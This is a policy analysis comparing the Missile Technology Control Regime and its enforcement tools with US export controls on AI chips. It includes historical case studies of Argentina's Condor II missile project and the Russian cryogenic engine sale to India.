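# What Missile Technology Controls Teach About Restricting the Diversion of AI Chips

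## How missile controls and AI chip controls work

Missile technology controls are the export rules, sanctions and enforcement operations that governments have used, mostly since 1987, to try to keep certain states from buying or building long-range missiles. The central one is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary agreement among supplier states to follow common rules restricting exports of missiles and missile technology. Since October 2022 the United States has used many of the same methods to limit China's access to AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips.

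Missile controls and AI chip controls both restrict sellers. A government that cannot persuade a rival to stop wanting a technology may still be able to keep the rival from buying it, provided that few countries sell it and the rival cannot soon make it at home. Missiles met these conditions fairly well in the late 1970s.

### Why missile programs needed foreign parts

A state that wanted ballistic missiles at that time could try to buy them from the Soviet Union, which sold the Scud-B, with a range of 280 km, to several Arab governments. Or it could build its own, as Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India were trying to do. According to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), all five programs depended on components, know-how and manufacturing equipment from a small number of mostly industrialised countries, among them France, Italy, the Soviet Union, the United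 Kingdom, the United States and West Germany.

The dependence came from how hard rockets are to make well. The propellant has to burn at a steady rate, so it must be mixed very evenly. The casing has to be light but strong enough to hold the pressure, and the nozzle has to survive the exhaust. Guidance needs gyroscopes and accelerometers so precise that few firms could supply them. Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in 1980 that a buyer could collect American missile technology "component by component, ostensibly for civilian purposes through normal commercial licensing procedures". *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the cover stories could range from farm implements to medical prosthetics. A civilian space program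 was even better cover because it needed the same rocket.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

In November 1982 President Reagan ordered US agencies to restrain the spread of nuclear-capable missiles and to involve the other supplier countries. Talks followed with the other G7 countries (Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany), and the seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987. They had agreed on a short set of guidelines and a technical annex listing the items to control, but they signed no treaty and set up no inspectorate. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export laws, and under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* the decision to allow a sale remains that government's "sole and sovereign judgement".

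The founders chose this loose form on purpose. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained why in an essay against turning the regime into a treaty (Speier, in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*). Parties to a treaty want assurance that whatever it does not prohibit is permitted, but the same component may go into an air-defence missile or into one that can carry a nuclear warhead. Policing such distinctions would have required a body like COCOM, the committee through which Western states reviewed exports to the Soviet bloc, and COCOM took up enormous staff time. States without missiles would also have demanded "peaceful" rocket technology in return for signing, and exporters would have hurried their sales through during the negotiations. The drawback of the looser form was that nobody could compel a lax member to tighten its controls, and several West European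 governments were lax at first, as the Condor II missile project soon showed.

The seven governments negotiating the MTCR argued for a year and a half about satellite launchers alone. Some worried that banning exports of peaceful space technology would reduce support for the regime. But launchers and ballistic missiles use interchangeable hardware and are made in the same factories, so controlling one does little without controlling the other. All seven governments eventually accepted this, and the MTCR restricts both equally.

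The regime's main dividing line is the ability to carry 500 kg over 300 km. A Pentagon working group tentatively chose those numbers in June 1983, according to Speier (1995), *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, a history of the talks. A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact theatre to which it expected such missiles to spread. A planner there who kept launchers well back from the front and wanted to hit targets well beyond it would need a range of about 300 km. (Bowen ties the distance mainly to the Middle East, but Speier took part in the talks.) The line therefore describes a delivery system for a crude atomic bomb. In 1993 the members extended their presumption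 of refusal to missiles of any size that a buyer means to use for nuclear, chemical or biological warheads.

Category I of the annex covers complete rockets and drones above the threshold, and major subsystems such as stages, engines and guidance sets. Governments normally refuse to export these whatever the stated purpose, and they never authorise the export of factories for making them. Category II covers dual-use parts and materials, including propellants, structural materials, flight instruments and navigation equipment. Officials judge these exports case by case, weighing the buyer's missile and space programs. If the goods could contribute to a delivery system, officials ask the buyer's government to promise that nobody will modify, copy or resell them without consent. The division reflects the 1983 working group's aim of stopping states from buying whole missiles or missile plants,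 so that they would have to build their weapons "out of smaller bits and pieces", which Speier calls a difficult undertaking.

Because each member decides for itself which exports to allow, a firm in one country could take an order that a neighbouring government had just refused. To prevent this, members notify one another of refusals and agree not to sell what a partner has denied, which is known as the "no undercut" rule. However, 65 percent of members were not reporting their refusals on time in 2002, according to US government auditors cited in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. Membership had grown from seven states to 35 by 2018 (Spector, 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*). China has promised to follow the guidelines but is not a member.

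### The tools of enforcement

The MTCR is only a common policy, which governments carry out with other instruments. These apply at different points in a purchase. Suppose a trading company orders a machine that winds carbon fibre into tubes, which could become gas cylinders or rocket casings.

Under list-based licensing, a manufacturer checks whether its machine is on a government list. If it is, the manufacturer must apply for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use, and officials grant or refuse it. This system does not control useful goods that are missing from the list. Bowen reports that in January 1989 a Pentagon official complained of having tried and failed for two years to get the Commerce Department to control mixers for rocket propellant. At that time the department could not legally stop an export on missile grounds unless the item was in the MTCR annex, and a series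 of sales to Iraq showed that no annex could list everything a missile engineer might want.

Catch-all controls fill that gap by covering goods according to their intended use. They require a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or has been told by the government, that the item may be meant for a weapons program. The United States adopted them for missiles in December 1990, in a package that the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* (1990) called the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. The Commerce Department had resisted, arguing that foreign competitors would face no such rule. The MTCR added its own catch-all controls in 2003. These controls depend on what the exporter knows, so a manufacturer who believes the gas cylinder story has no reason to apply for a licence.

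American licensing did not reach a foreign firm selling its own country's goods. In November 1990 Congress therefore passed a law that obliges the president to impose sanctions on American and foreign companies and individuals that take part in trade the MTCR prohibits. A sanctioned foreign firm loses American export licences and government contracts for a set term. The United States sanctioned Armscor, the South African state arms company, for two years after it received rocket technology from Israel. The law exempts a sale that another member government authorised, unless the seller obtained the authorisation by fraud. President George H. W. Bush's administration fought the bill because it wanted to stay free to weigh missile sales against other interests, but it then used the law to get promises of restraint from Israel, China and Russia.

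Two further tools work by naming people and firms. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom sellers may not send controlled US goods without a licence. According to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a party has been involved or may become involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests before they can list it. An interagency committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. A financial designation goes further, because it freezes a party's assets, and foreigners who deal with that party risk the same treatment. Neither tool works well against a front company, a firm that buys in its own name to hide the real buyer, until somebody identifies that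 buyer.

If the machine ships anyway, customs officers can still seize it in transit. The United States has built the Proliferation Security Initiative, a network of states ready to stop suspect cargoes. Seizure depends on good intelligence and a port or coastal state willing to act. It is especially useful against transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination.

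An end-use check is an inspection after export to verify that goods are where and with whom the exporter declared. It can reveal that a machine is missing, but usually too late to recover it, so much of its value comes from making later licences depend on the result. Prosecution is slower still. The December 1990 package introduced civil and criminal penalties for US citizens who knowingly help spread missile technology, but a court can jail a broker only if prosecutors can get hold of that person.

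The UN Security Council can turn missile controls from a policy of some suppliers into an obligation for all states. Spector explains that the council's embargoes on North Korea and Iran used the MTCR annex to define the forbidden goods but removed the discretion that MTCR members keep, effectively banning every item on it. The council also required inspection of cargo going into or out of North Korea. Such an embargo needs the consent of all five permanent members, including China and Russia.

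### The American controls on AI chips

Computers were part of this history long before AI chips. The same White House statement of December 1990 announced decisions on long-pending applications to sell high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China. President Bush approved several of the sales on the condition that safeguards would keep the machines in civilian use.

The rule of 7 October 2022 was much broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance. It created new control categories for high-performance chips and computers that contain them, required a licence to send either to China, and told applicants to expect refusal in most cases. It also added a catch-all end-use control for supercomputers in China, with the same "knows or is informed"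 test that missile exporters had faced since 1990.

The 2022 chip rule differs most from the missile model in its legal reach. The MTCR depends on each supplier government to police its own firms. The 2022 rule is unilateral, and it covers chips made abroad if their makers used certain American technology or software, or a plant that is itself a product of such technology. Factories in Taiwan need American tools to make Nvidia's most advanced chips. The United States could therefore regulate the trade without first persuading six other governments, as it did for the MTCR, although it still needs foreign customs services and courts to enforce the rule abroad.

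Chip controls use a performance threshold, just as missile controls use 500 kg and 300 km for rockets. The main measure is total processing performance, roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The strictest control begins at 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this test in October 2023, revising the bureau's first rule. The 2022 version covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, and Nvidia had responded by selling China versions with slower links. The revision dropped the speed test and added performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area, to stop sellers from avoiding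 the control by offering a larger number of smaller chips. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, quoted the bureau's explanation that chips under the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The bureau replaced its first chip threshold after about a year, while the MTCR has kept the same numbers since 1987.

Licensing also depends on destination, and the rules on this have changed repeatedly. They applied to China first. From November 2023, a licence was required for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the buyer was located elsewhere. The bureau repeated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In January 2025 it issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which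 the next administration declined to enforce from May 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the formal repeal came only in November 2026, in a rule that also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips would be diverted from those countries.

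Public debate often lumps together the different ways a Chinese company can end up using an American chip. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user or place that its export rules did not allow, for instance when a reseller in Southeast Asia declares itself the final customer and then ships its servers to Shenzhen. In a licensed sale, the Commerce Department has approved the export and the chips arrive openly. Licensing terms can change quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. In missile-control terms, this was something like a move from Category I to Category II.

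Remote access means using chips in another country over a network. A Chinese developer can rent time in a Malaysian data centre, for example, without any chip entering China. Controls built around the shipment of goods dealt poorly with this, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for large-scale remote access. The rule is meant to stop what *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes as circumvention through data centres in third countries. How far earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful is still in dispute.

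### What it means to slow a program

A control rarely stops a determined state outright, so it is better judged by how much it slowed the program. Four effects can be measured, at least in principle. Delay is the number of years the control added before the state had a working missile. Added cost includes the premium that smugglers charge and the expense of domestic substitution, which means replacing a denied import with a home-made equivalent. Lower quality or quantity means a shorter range, worse accuracy or fewer missiles. For AI it means weaker or fewer chips, which analysts count in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100. The fourth effect, cancellation of the program, is the easiest to see.

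These effects trade off against one another. A government that pays three times the price for a smuggled machine loses money but perhaps no time. If it waits and learns to build the machine itself, it loses years but may end up better placed than before, with an industry that no foreign supplier can cut off. CSIS argues that American restraint in selling drones and missiles to friendly states spurred new arms industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel.

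Measuring any of the four requires estimating what the program would have done without the control, which nobody can observe. South Africa, for example, gave up its ballistic missile program and the closely linked satellite launcher in 1994, and both appear on lists of the MTCR's successes. The United States had sanctioned Armscor, pressed Pretoria to end the launcher and pointed out that it would never pay for itself in a market that proven rockets already dominated. But in the same few years South Africa also gave up its nuclear weapons, joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and replaced the apartheid government. By then, a missile designed for a nuclear warhead had lost most of its purpose. Any of these could explain the decision, and they happened too close together for the timing to show which did.

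Spector lists nine such successes. He concedes that outside events helped in virtually all of them, but argues that the MTCR gave diplomats a standard to press for when an opportunity arose. Evidence from inside a program, such as a flight test that engineers postponed because they lacked a part or an inspector's inventory of equipment that never worked, would do more to settle these cases than the date the program ended. Few programs have public records of this kind.

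## Condor II, a joint missile project that was cancelled

Condor II was a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq tried to develop together in the 1980s. It was planned to carry a 500 kg warhead 800 to 1,000 km, a range far beyond the MTCR's threshold, but it never flew. American officials have since treated its cancellation as the best evidence that missile controls work. In 2000, Michael Hardin, a former CIA analyst, called it the most successful case of missile nonproliferation. The project also left better records than most, including court papers, declassified intelligence assessments and secret Argentine decrees. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Chronology* (2010) brings many of them together. According to these records, the program was running out of money at about the time governments began to act against it.

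### Three partners and one missile

In 1979, Argentina's air force began work on Condor I, a single-stage rocket with a range of about 150 km, which it presented as a tool for weather research. The main contractor was Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB), a German aerospace firm partly owned by the state. When the Falklands War began in 1982, France stopped arms deliveries, which left Argentina with five Exocet anti-ship missiles for the whole conflict. After the defeat, some fifty air force veterans spent 70 days discussing what had gone wrong and drew up a ten-year plan that included a missile able to hit the islands from the mainland. The French embargo was therefore one of the reasons Argentina started Condor II.

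Argentina could not pay for such a missile, but Iraq, then at war with Iran, could. Iraq agreed to join in 1984 on condition that the new missile fly at least five times as far as Condor I, enough to reach Tehran or Tel Aviv. The longer range required technology that would attract American and British attention, so the Iraqis suggested using Egypt as a go-between. In October 1984 an Egyptian delegation acting for Iraq signed an agreement in Buenos Aires for a $3.2 billion project. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Overview*, Iraq promised just over three-quarters of the money.

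Egypt and Iraq were each to receive 200 missiles and a factory for making more. Argentina would host the program, develop the solid propellant and bring in its European contractors from Condor I. An American official later told the Risk Report, a newsletter on weapons proliferation, that the goal was to develop the missile in Argentina "and then pass the cookbook to Egypt and Iraq" (Risk Report's *Egypt's Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*).

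According to Hardin, engineers first put a liquid-fuel second stage, based on an upper stage of the European Ariane space rocket, on top of a solid-fuel first stage. When that combination gave trouble, they designed a solid-fuel second stage. A liquid engine can be shut down by closing its valves, but a solid motor burns until its propellant is gone. Since a ballistic missile's speed when thrust ends determines where it lands, the new stage needed another way to end thrust at the right moment. The partners would have had to design or buy that technology and prove it in flight, which they never did.

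### The Consen network

Consen, an engineering group based in Zug, Switzerland, managed the technical side of the project. Argentina had hired it in 1980 to advise on Condor I. Consen was nominally independent of MBB, but it used MBB's office space and hired more than ten of MBB's senior missile experts. It was at the centre of a group of related companies in Argentina, Austria, Germany, Monaco, the United Kingdom and New Jersey. Consen and two of these companies, IFAT and Desintec, signed the 1984 contracts with the Argentine air force.

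The journalist Alan Friedman obtained an internal Consen document from June 1987 that lists the main suppliers. MBB was to provide guidance systems and general know-how, and SNIA-BPD, a subsidiary of Fiat, was to provide the motors and solid fuel. MAN of West Germany was to make the mobile launchers, and Sagem of France was to make the inertial navigation systems, which track a missile's position from its own movements. The document dates from two months after West Germany, Italy and France joined in announcing the MTCR. Other help came from Sweden and Switzerland, which, as Bowen points out, were outside the regime.

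Much of the equipment arrived before the Missile Technology Control Regime existed. A German-Austrian company, BOWAS, started building the propellant plant at Falda del Carmen, near the Argentine city of Córdoba, in 1979. SNIA legally sold the program three American-made propellant mixers in 1983. By early 1986 the site was complete, with 45 buildings, many of them underground, and 150 scientists from Germany, France and Italy had come to work there. Consen's staff often paid well above the market price for parts, perhaps to stay on good terms with their former employers.

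The network also got around a US refusal. The State Department had turned down Egypt's request for fuel-air explosives, weapons that ignite a cloud of fuel. Egypt had said it wanted them to clear mines from the desert. In March 1984 IFAT commissioned a study of the same weapon from the British subsidiary of the American company Honeywell, for between $100,000 and $200,000. A consultant who worked for both firms assured Honeywell that its logos would be removed from the report before the Egyptians saw it. Honeywell delivered the 141-page report that December.

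### Exposure, 1984 to 1988

British, Israeli and American intelligence agencies knew of Condor II by 1984, and the *Sunday Times* of London published a first account that year. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, whose government had an interest in stopping missiles that could reach the Falklands, pressed the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, to end German involvement. In June 1985 an MBB director, Karl Adolf Hammer, told an Argentine general that political pressure was forcing the company out, and offered to move the work abroad with a group of MBB experts. Hammer later ran IFAT, and MBB later admitted that it had carried out a feasibility study for Condor II as late as 1987. This first round of pressure ended MBB's open involvement, but many of its engineers kept working on the project.

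Pressure resumed after the MTCR's announcement. In autumn 1987 American and British officials said that SNIA was supplying the project in violation of the regime, and by December the *Financial Times* had reported on a joint Egyptian and Argentine missile plan. Early in 1988 Italian officials found four stabiliser fins for the missile, and the Italian government had them destroyed at Washington's urging. Italian fin production was still stalled at the end of the year, when the manager responsible decided to make the fins at Falda del Carmen instead. The documented delay lasted most of a year, but it affected only a simple part that Argentina could make itself.

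Consen's head, Ekkehard Schrotz, also adapted and began sending technology through an office in Monaco, where regulation was loose. In May 1988 a bomb destroyed his car, and in June somebody broke into the Zug office and searched the files. A little-known pro-Iranian group said it had planted the bomb, while others blamed Israel's intelligence service, Mossad. MBB's former missile specialists had retired by late 1990, and a British newspaper attributed this to threats to their safety, bad publicity and government pressure. Violence may therefore account for some of the effect that officials credit to export controls.

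### The Helmy case

The most effective single prosecution was that of Abdelkader Helmy in the United States. Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket specialist with a secret-level security clearance, worked at Aerojet Solid Propulsion near Sacramento. According to the Risk Report, Egypt's defence minister, Abdel Halim Abu Ghazala, recruited him to obtain American materials for the missile. The most important was carbon-carbon, a composite of carbon fibres in solid carbon that withstands extreme heat and is used in rocket nozzles and the nose cones of warheads re-entering the atmosphere.

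In June 1988 customs agents arrested Helmy's associates as a box of carbon fibre was about to be loaded onto an Egyptian military transport plane in Baltimore, the Los Angeles Times reported in *5 Cited in Plot to Ship Missile Components*. According to court papers, James Huffman, a salesman for a defence company, allegedly bought the goods and shipped them to Baltimore, where an Egyptian lieutenant colonel at the embassy's procurement office arranged the flight. Another Egyptian colonel allegedly directed the operation from Salzburg, where Consen had two affiliates. Between December 1987 and March 1988 Helmy and his wife allegedly received more than $1 million by wire from Switzerland.

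Prosecutors could not charge the lieutenant colonel because he had diplomatic immunity. Helmy pleaded guilty in June 1989 to one count of illegally exporting about 420 pounds (190 kg) of carbon-carbon. He received 46 months in prison and a fine of more than $350,000, and Huffman received 41 months. The order in *U.S. v. Helmy* (1989), from the U.S. District Court, E.D. California, shows that prosecutors had charged the two men under existing American laws on arms exports and dual-use goods, so neither conviction depended on the MTCR.

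The US Defense Intelligence Agency told the prosecutor in September 1989 that, without Helmy and his partners, completion of the program was "doubtful". But the agency was helping the prosecution when it wrote this, and Consen had already filed for bankruptcy. Owen Sirrs, a historian of Egyptian missile programs, goes further, saying that the indictment broke up the whole network. The evidence of a political effect in Cairo is stronger than the evidence of a delay to the missile. President Hosni Mubarak dismissed Abu Ghazala in April 1989, and that September an American official told Congress that Egypt had ended its cooperation with Iraq on Condor II.

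### Closing the European supply

At their first plenary meeting, held in Rome in September 1988, the MTCR's members named Condor II a "project of concern" that they would try to block through export controls and diplomacy. Under pressure from the United States and Argentina's own foreign ministry, the Argentine air force had already called off a public test launch planned for August, to which it had invited the American ambassador. In October American officials stopped APV Chemical Machinery from exporting propellant mixers to Iraq. The company had sold mixers to SNIA in the early 1980s, and some had ended up at Falda del Carmen.

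West Germany and Italy moved more slowly. West German customs officers raided MBB's offices in April 1989, days before a BBC documentary on the project. Vice President Dan Quayle said the United States had pressed Bonn to act, while a German minister said nothing illegal had happened. In July Italian police detained nine former SNIA employees, searched the company's premises and implicated twenty front companies in four countries. The case collapsed in November 1992 because the men had done their work for Condor before Italy passed its law on exports of arms and military technology. No Italian law had forbidden the trade while the missile's motors were being developed, though the investigation may still have frightened other suppliers.

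Lasting reform came only after the project had ended. Britain introduced a catch-all control for missile goods in August 1991, according to a ministerial answer in the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1991). After the Gulf War, European countries had seen what Iraq had bought from them, and a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States says that they considerably tightened their export control systems.

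### Menem and the air force

The missile project continued after Argentina returned to civilian rule in December 1983. President Raúl Alfonsín signed secret decrees in 1985 and 1987 that approved the export contracts and let the work go on. His government valued the European technology that the project brought in. Alfonsín also had reason to keep the air force on his side, because army officers rebelled three times between April 1987 and December 1988. During one of those revolts, air force planes flew over the rebels' positions in support of the government.

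Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in July 1989, with inflation at 150 percent a month and the country $4 billion behind on a foreign debt of $64 billion. In September President George H. W. Bush urged him to suspend Condor II, and a Pentagon official told Argentina's air force chief that the country would get no credits or assistance otherwise. Menem told reporters in Washington that he would continue the project. That month he also met the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, who believed that Menem's campaign had promised him the missile in return for money. Domingo Cavallo, then foreign minister, recalls in his memoir that Menem tried to put Gaddafi off by saying the missile had no guidance system. Gaddafi replied that an unguided missile would do, so long as it worried the Americans. By Cavallo's account, Menem left determined to end the project.

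Argentina took several attempts to end the project. According to an American military report of December 1989, Menem had ordered the missile dropped in October, but there had been signs of continuing work since. In April 1990 the defence minister announced a halt, citing "a political decision and lack of funds". A few weeks later, the air force chief told a State Department official that the project had died. The official answered that it had died many times, "but still it continues dying".

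On 20 July 1990, two weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Menem signed a secret decree dissolving the state company that ran the work and rescinding its export contracts. The invasion therefore cannot explain the decision, though it made the Iraqi connection far more embarrassing. In August Menem cancelled Consen's contract, according to a CIA report summarised in *Missile Programs*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists.

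The air force kept resisting. American officials who toured the sites in January 1991 left unconvinced that work had stopped, and in May officers turned away another American team whose visit Menem had approved. By then he had crushed a fourth army rebellion and was strong enough to confront the air force. When a former air force commander said that without Condor Argentina would become a "banana republic", Menem had him put under house arrest for 30 days. A decree of 28 May 1991 ordered the missile's complete and irreversible cancellation.

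### Why the project ended

Lack of money explains much of the cancellation. Iraq stopped funding the project in 1988 or 1989, as its war with Iran ended and its own program of modified Soviet missiles advanced. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimates that continuing without its partners would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion. Menem's heavily indebted government could not have raised that much, even if it had wanted to continue.

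The cause of the technical problems is harder to identify. A dummy launch in 1988 to test preparations and software revealed serious faults, and late that year the project stalled because engineers could not get the guidance and control systems to work together. Newspapers in Argentina and Brazil reported test flights in 1989, but according to a CIA assessment from June 1990, guidance and control problems had prevented a first flight. The embargo had not kept all guidance equipment out of Argentina, since the air force later surrendered two electronic guidance systems and three computers. The program lacked the skill to integrate the parts, which foreign engineers might have supplied. But by September 1989 guidance work had been idle for months for lack of money, so the missing expertise could be due to the embargo, the shortage of funds, or both.

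In the same assessment, CIA analysts expected Iraq to begin producing Condor II by the early 1990s if foreign help continued, and by the mid-to-late 1990s if it stopped. By that estimate, cutting off suppliers would have delayed production by several years. The analysts also thought it would be "difficult, if not impossible, to stop" Iraq's missile projects. They credited the MTCR, along with other international pressure and technical difficulties, with bringing the work in Argentina and Egypt almost to a halt by July 1989.

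American diplomacy had the most influence on the final decision. Argentina needed debt relief, and Cavallo concluded that it would get neither good relations with Washington nor help from the World Bank while Condor continued. Argentina had also been in debt under Alfonsín, but the Reagan administration was apparently reluctant to press him about the missile during debt rescheduling talks in September 1988. Under Menem, by contrast, Washington made its help conditional on ending the project, and Menem wanted a close alliance with the United States enough to confront his own air force.

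Egypt had its own reasons to leave the project. It was short of funds and had complained that Consen was behind schedule. Washington also pressed Mubarak from late 1987, and his government, which received about $2 billion a year in American aid, had strong reason to listen. But the aid continued untouched after the Helmy arrests, so Egypt's dependence on it is a weaker explanation for the withdrawal than it looks.

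American pressure on an indebted government and the loss of Iraqi money were probably the main reasons for the cancellation. Enforcement mattered because it slowed the work in 1988 and 1989, so when Menem made his choice, there was no finished missile for the air force to keep or Libya to buy. If the suppliers had continued unhindered, he might have inherited a tested weapon and customers for it.

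### What the partners did next

Argentina gave up its hardware slowly and got access to American technology in return. In January 1993 it shipped 14 engines and some missile bodies to Spain, from where they were to go to the United States to be destroyed, but air force officers kept the guidance systems. The government delivered those only in September, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq*. Washington meanwhile agreed to sell Argentina advanced computers and aeronautical guidance systems, and the air force announced the purchase of 40 American Skyhawk aircraft. Argentina joined the MTCR in November 1993. About twenty engineers, most of them from Condor, built a small satellite that a Russian rocket launched in 1996. In 2007 the country tested a new rocket, Tronador, as a step towards a satellite launcher.

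Iraq started its own Condor factories in 1987. The Gulf War ended that program, and in 1993 UN inspectors found two Argentine-made motors in Iraq.

Egypt already had another source of missiles. In the early 1980s, before the Condor contracts, it had sent at least two of its Soviet Scuds to North Korea for copying, and North Korea had promised in return to help Egypt build its own. The Scud was cruder than the Condor and had a much shorter range, but North Korea was outside the MTCR and had no wish to please Washington. By the mid-1990s Egypt could produce Scud-Bs and was receiving North Korean materials for a version with a range of up to 600 km. The United States could sanction both buyer and seller, but a US official admitted to the Risk Report that it found hostile states easier to discuss than friendly ones such as Egypt.

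## Rocket engines for India and a satellite launcher for Brazil

In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), India's civilian space agency, agreed to buy rocket engines and the technology for making them from Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency. The United States spent the next two and a half years breaking up the sale. In the same period it persuaded its allies to withhold parts and know-how that Brazil needed for a small satellite launcher. Argentina had given up Condor II, but India and Brazil kept going, which makes it easier to estimate how many years denial delayed them. India successfully flew its own engine in January 2014, while Brazil's launcher never put a satellite into orbit.

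### Why a satellite engine counted as missile technology

ISRO wanted the engine for its Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV). India's communications satellites weighed about two tonnes and had to reach an orbit 36,000 km up. The smaller rocket ISRO was then building could not get them there, so India paid foreign agencies to launch them. The simplest solution was to replace that rocket's top two stages with a single cryogenic stage.

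A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. According to The Wire's *Why ISRO's New Engine and Mk III Rocket Are Reasons to Forget*, its exhaust leaves at 4.55 km per second, against 3.42 km per second for the storable liquids that ISRO already used. Faster exhaust gives a rocket more speed from each kilogram of propellant. But hydrogen stays liquid only below about −253 °C and oxygen only below about −183 °C. Ordinary metals turn brittle at such temperatures, and hydrogen leaks easily.

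These properties make the engine a poor choice for a weapon. An army wants missiles it can fire at short notice, but fuelling a cryogenic stage and preparing it for launch takes days. No country has fielded a missile with such an engine.

The MTCR takes no account of this and classifies a rocket engine by total impulse, which is thrust multiplied by burning time. Category I starts at 1.1 million newton-seconds. Total impulse also equals the mass of propellant multiplied by the exhaust velocity. The stage that Glavkosmos offered held 12 tonnes of propellant, so its total impulse was about 12,000 kg × 4,550 m/s, or 55 million newton-seconds, which is fifty times the threshold.

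American officials had a better argument than the arithmetic, which was that the technology supplied with the engines had military uses. Frontline, an Indian news magazine, cites a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, which found that this worried Washington more than the engines themselves. Experience of joining rocket stages, for instance, carries over to long-range missiles. India had also moved technology from its space program to its missiles before. *Cooperation in Space and Missiles* (Milhollin, 1998) traces the Agni, India's largest nuclear-capable missile, back to the civilian space program that NASA had helped to start in 1963.

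### The sale and the sanctions

ISRO turned to Glavkosmos only after failing to get cryogenic engine technology elsewhere. An ISRO team had recommended building a cryogenic engine in 1983, but the project received no money until 1986. By then ISRO's managers were leaning towards buying the technology. They estimated that India would need 15 years to develop an engine on its own and six if it imported the know-how. Japan refused to sell, talks with the United States failed, and France asked for 10 billion rupees, which the Indian finance ministry thought was too much. Two former ISRO officials, whose history Frontline quotes, say that a French company had offered the same engine in the 1970s for a thousandth of that price. ISRO had turned it down to concentrate on other work.

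Glavkosmos asked 2.35 billion rupees, about $128 million, for two flight-ready stages and the means to make more. But Moscow had promised in June 1990 to follow the MTCR's guidelines, and that November the US Congress passed a law requiring sanctions on foreign firms that broke them. S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in ISRO's launch vehicle office, warned colleagues that sanctions would follow and that the failing Soviet Union would not withstand American pressure. He later said that "no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me", according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

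The United States imposed two-year sanctions on both agencies on 11 May 1992, including a ban on selling to the United States. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) said the sanctions could be waived if the agencies dropped the deal, but they did not. President George H. W. Bush's administration also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, access to the satellite launch market and a role in the international space station. Bowen attributes that offer's failure to Russia's arms industry, which wanted to remain free to export.

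In June 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration warned of further sanctions while offering space business that officials valued in the "billions", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993). Russia agreed on 15 July to freeze the sale and renegotiate it. The next day a Russian diplomat handed India's ambassador a paper in which Glavkosmos invoked force majeure, the clause that excuses a party when outside events prevent it from carrying out a contract.

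### What Russia got

In September 1993 the United States promised Russia's space program $400 million over four years. It also let Russian rockets carry up to eight Western satellites, plus one named satellite, to high orbits, according to the Federal Register (1994). In December it invited Russia to become a full partner in the space station. In return Russia signed a memorandum committing to the MTCR guidelines. Estimates of the Indian contract's value ranged from $120 million to $350 million, much of it for the technology. An American official thought the engines alone might sell for only $2 million or $3 million each.

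Officials and scholars have disagreed about what the launch quota was for. John Holum of the State Department told senators that it was part of the solution to the Indian problem. Zaborsky (2000) argued from the wording of the launch agreements that business motives had always come first. A quota could serve both purposes, because it let Russia into a lucrative market, protected American launch companies from cheap Russian rockets, and gave Washington something to take away if Russia broke its word.

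In 1994 Washington declined to support full Russian membership of the MTCR because of reports that Russia was still selling dual-use missile goods to China, India and Libya. The next year it caught Russia helping Brazil with its launcher, waived sanctions, and backed Russian membership anyway. The other members agreed in August 1995.

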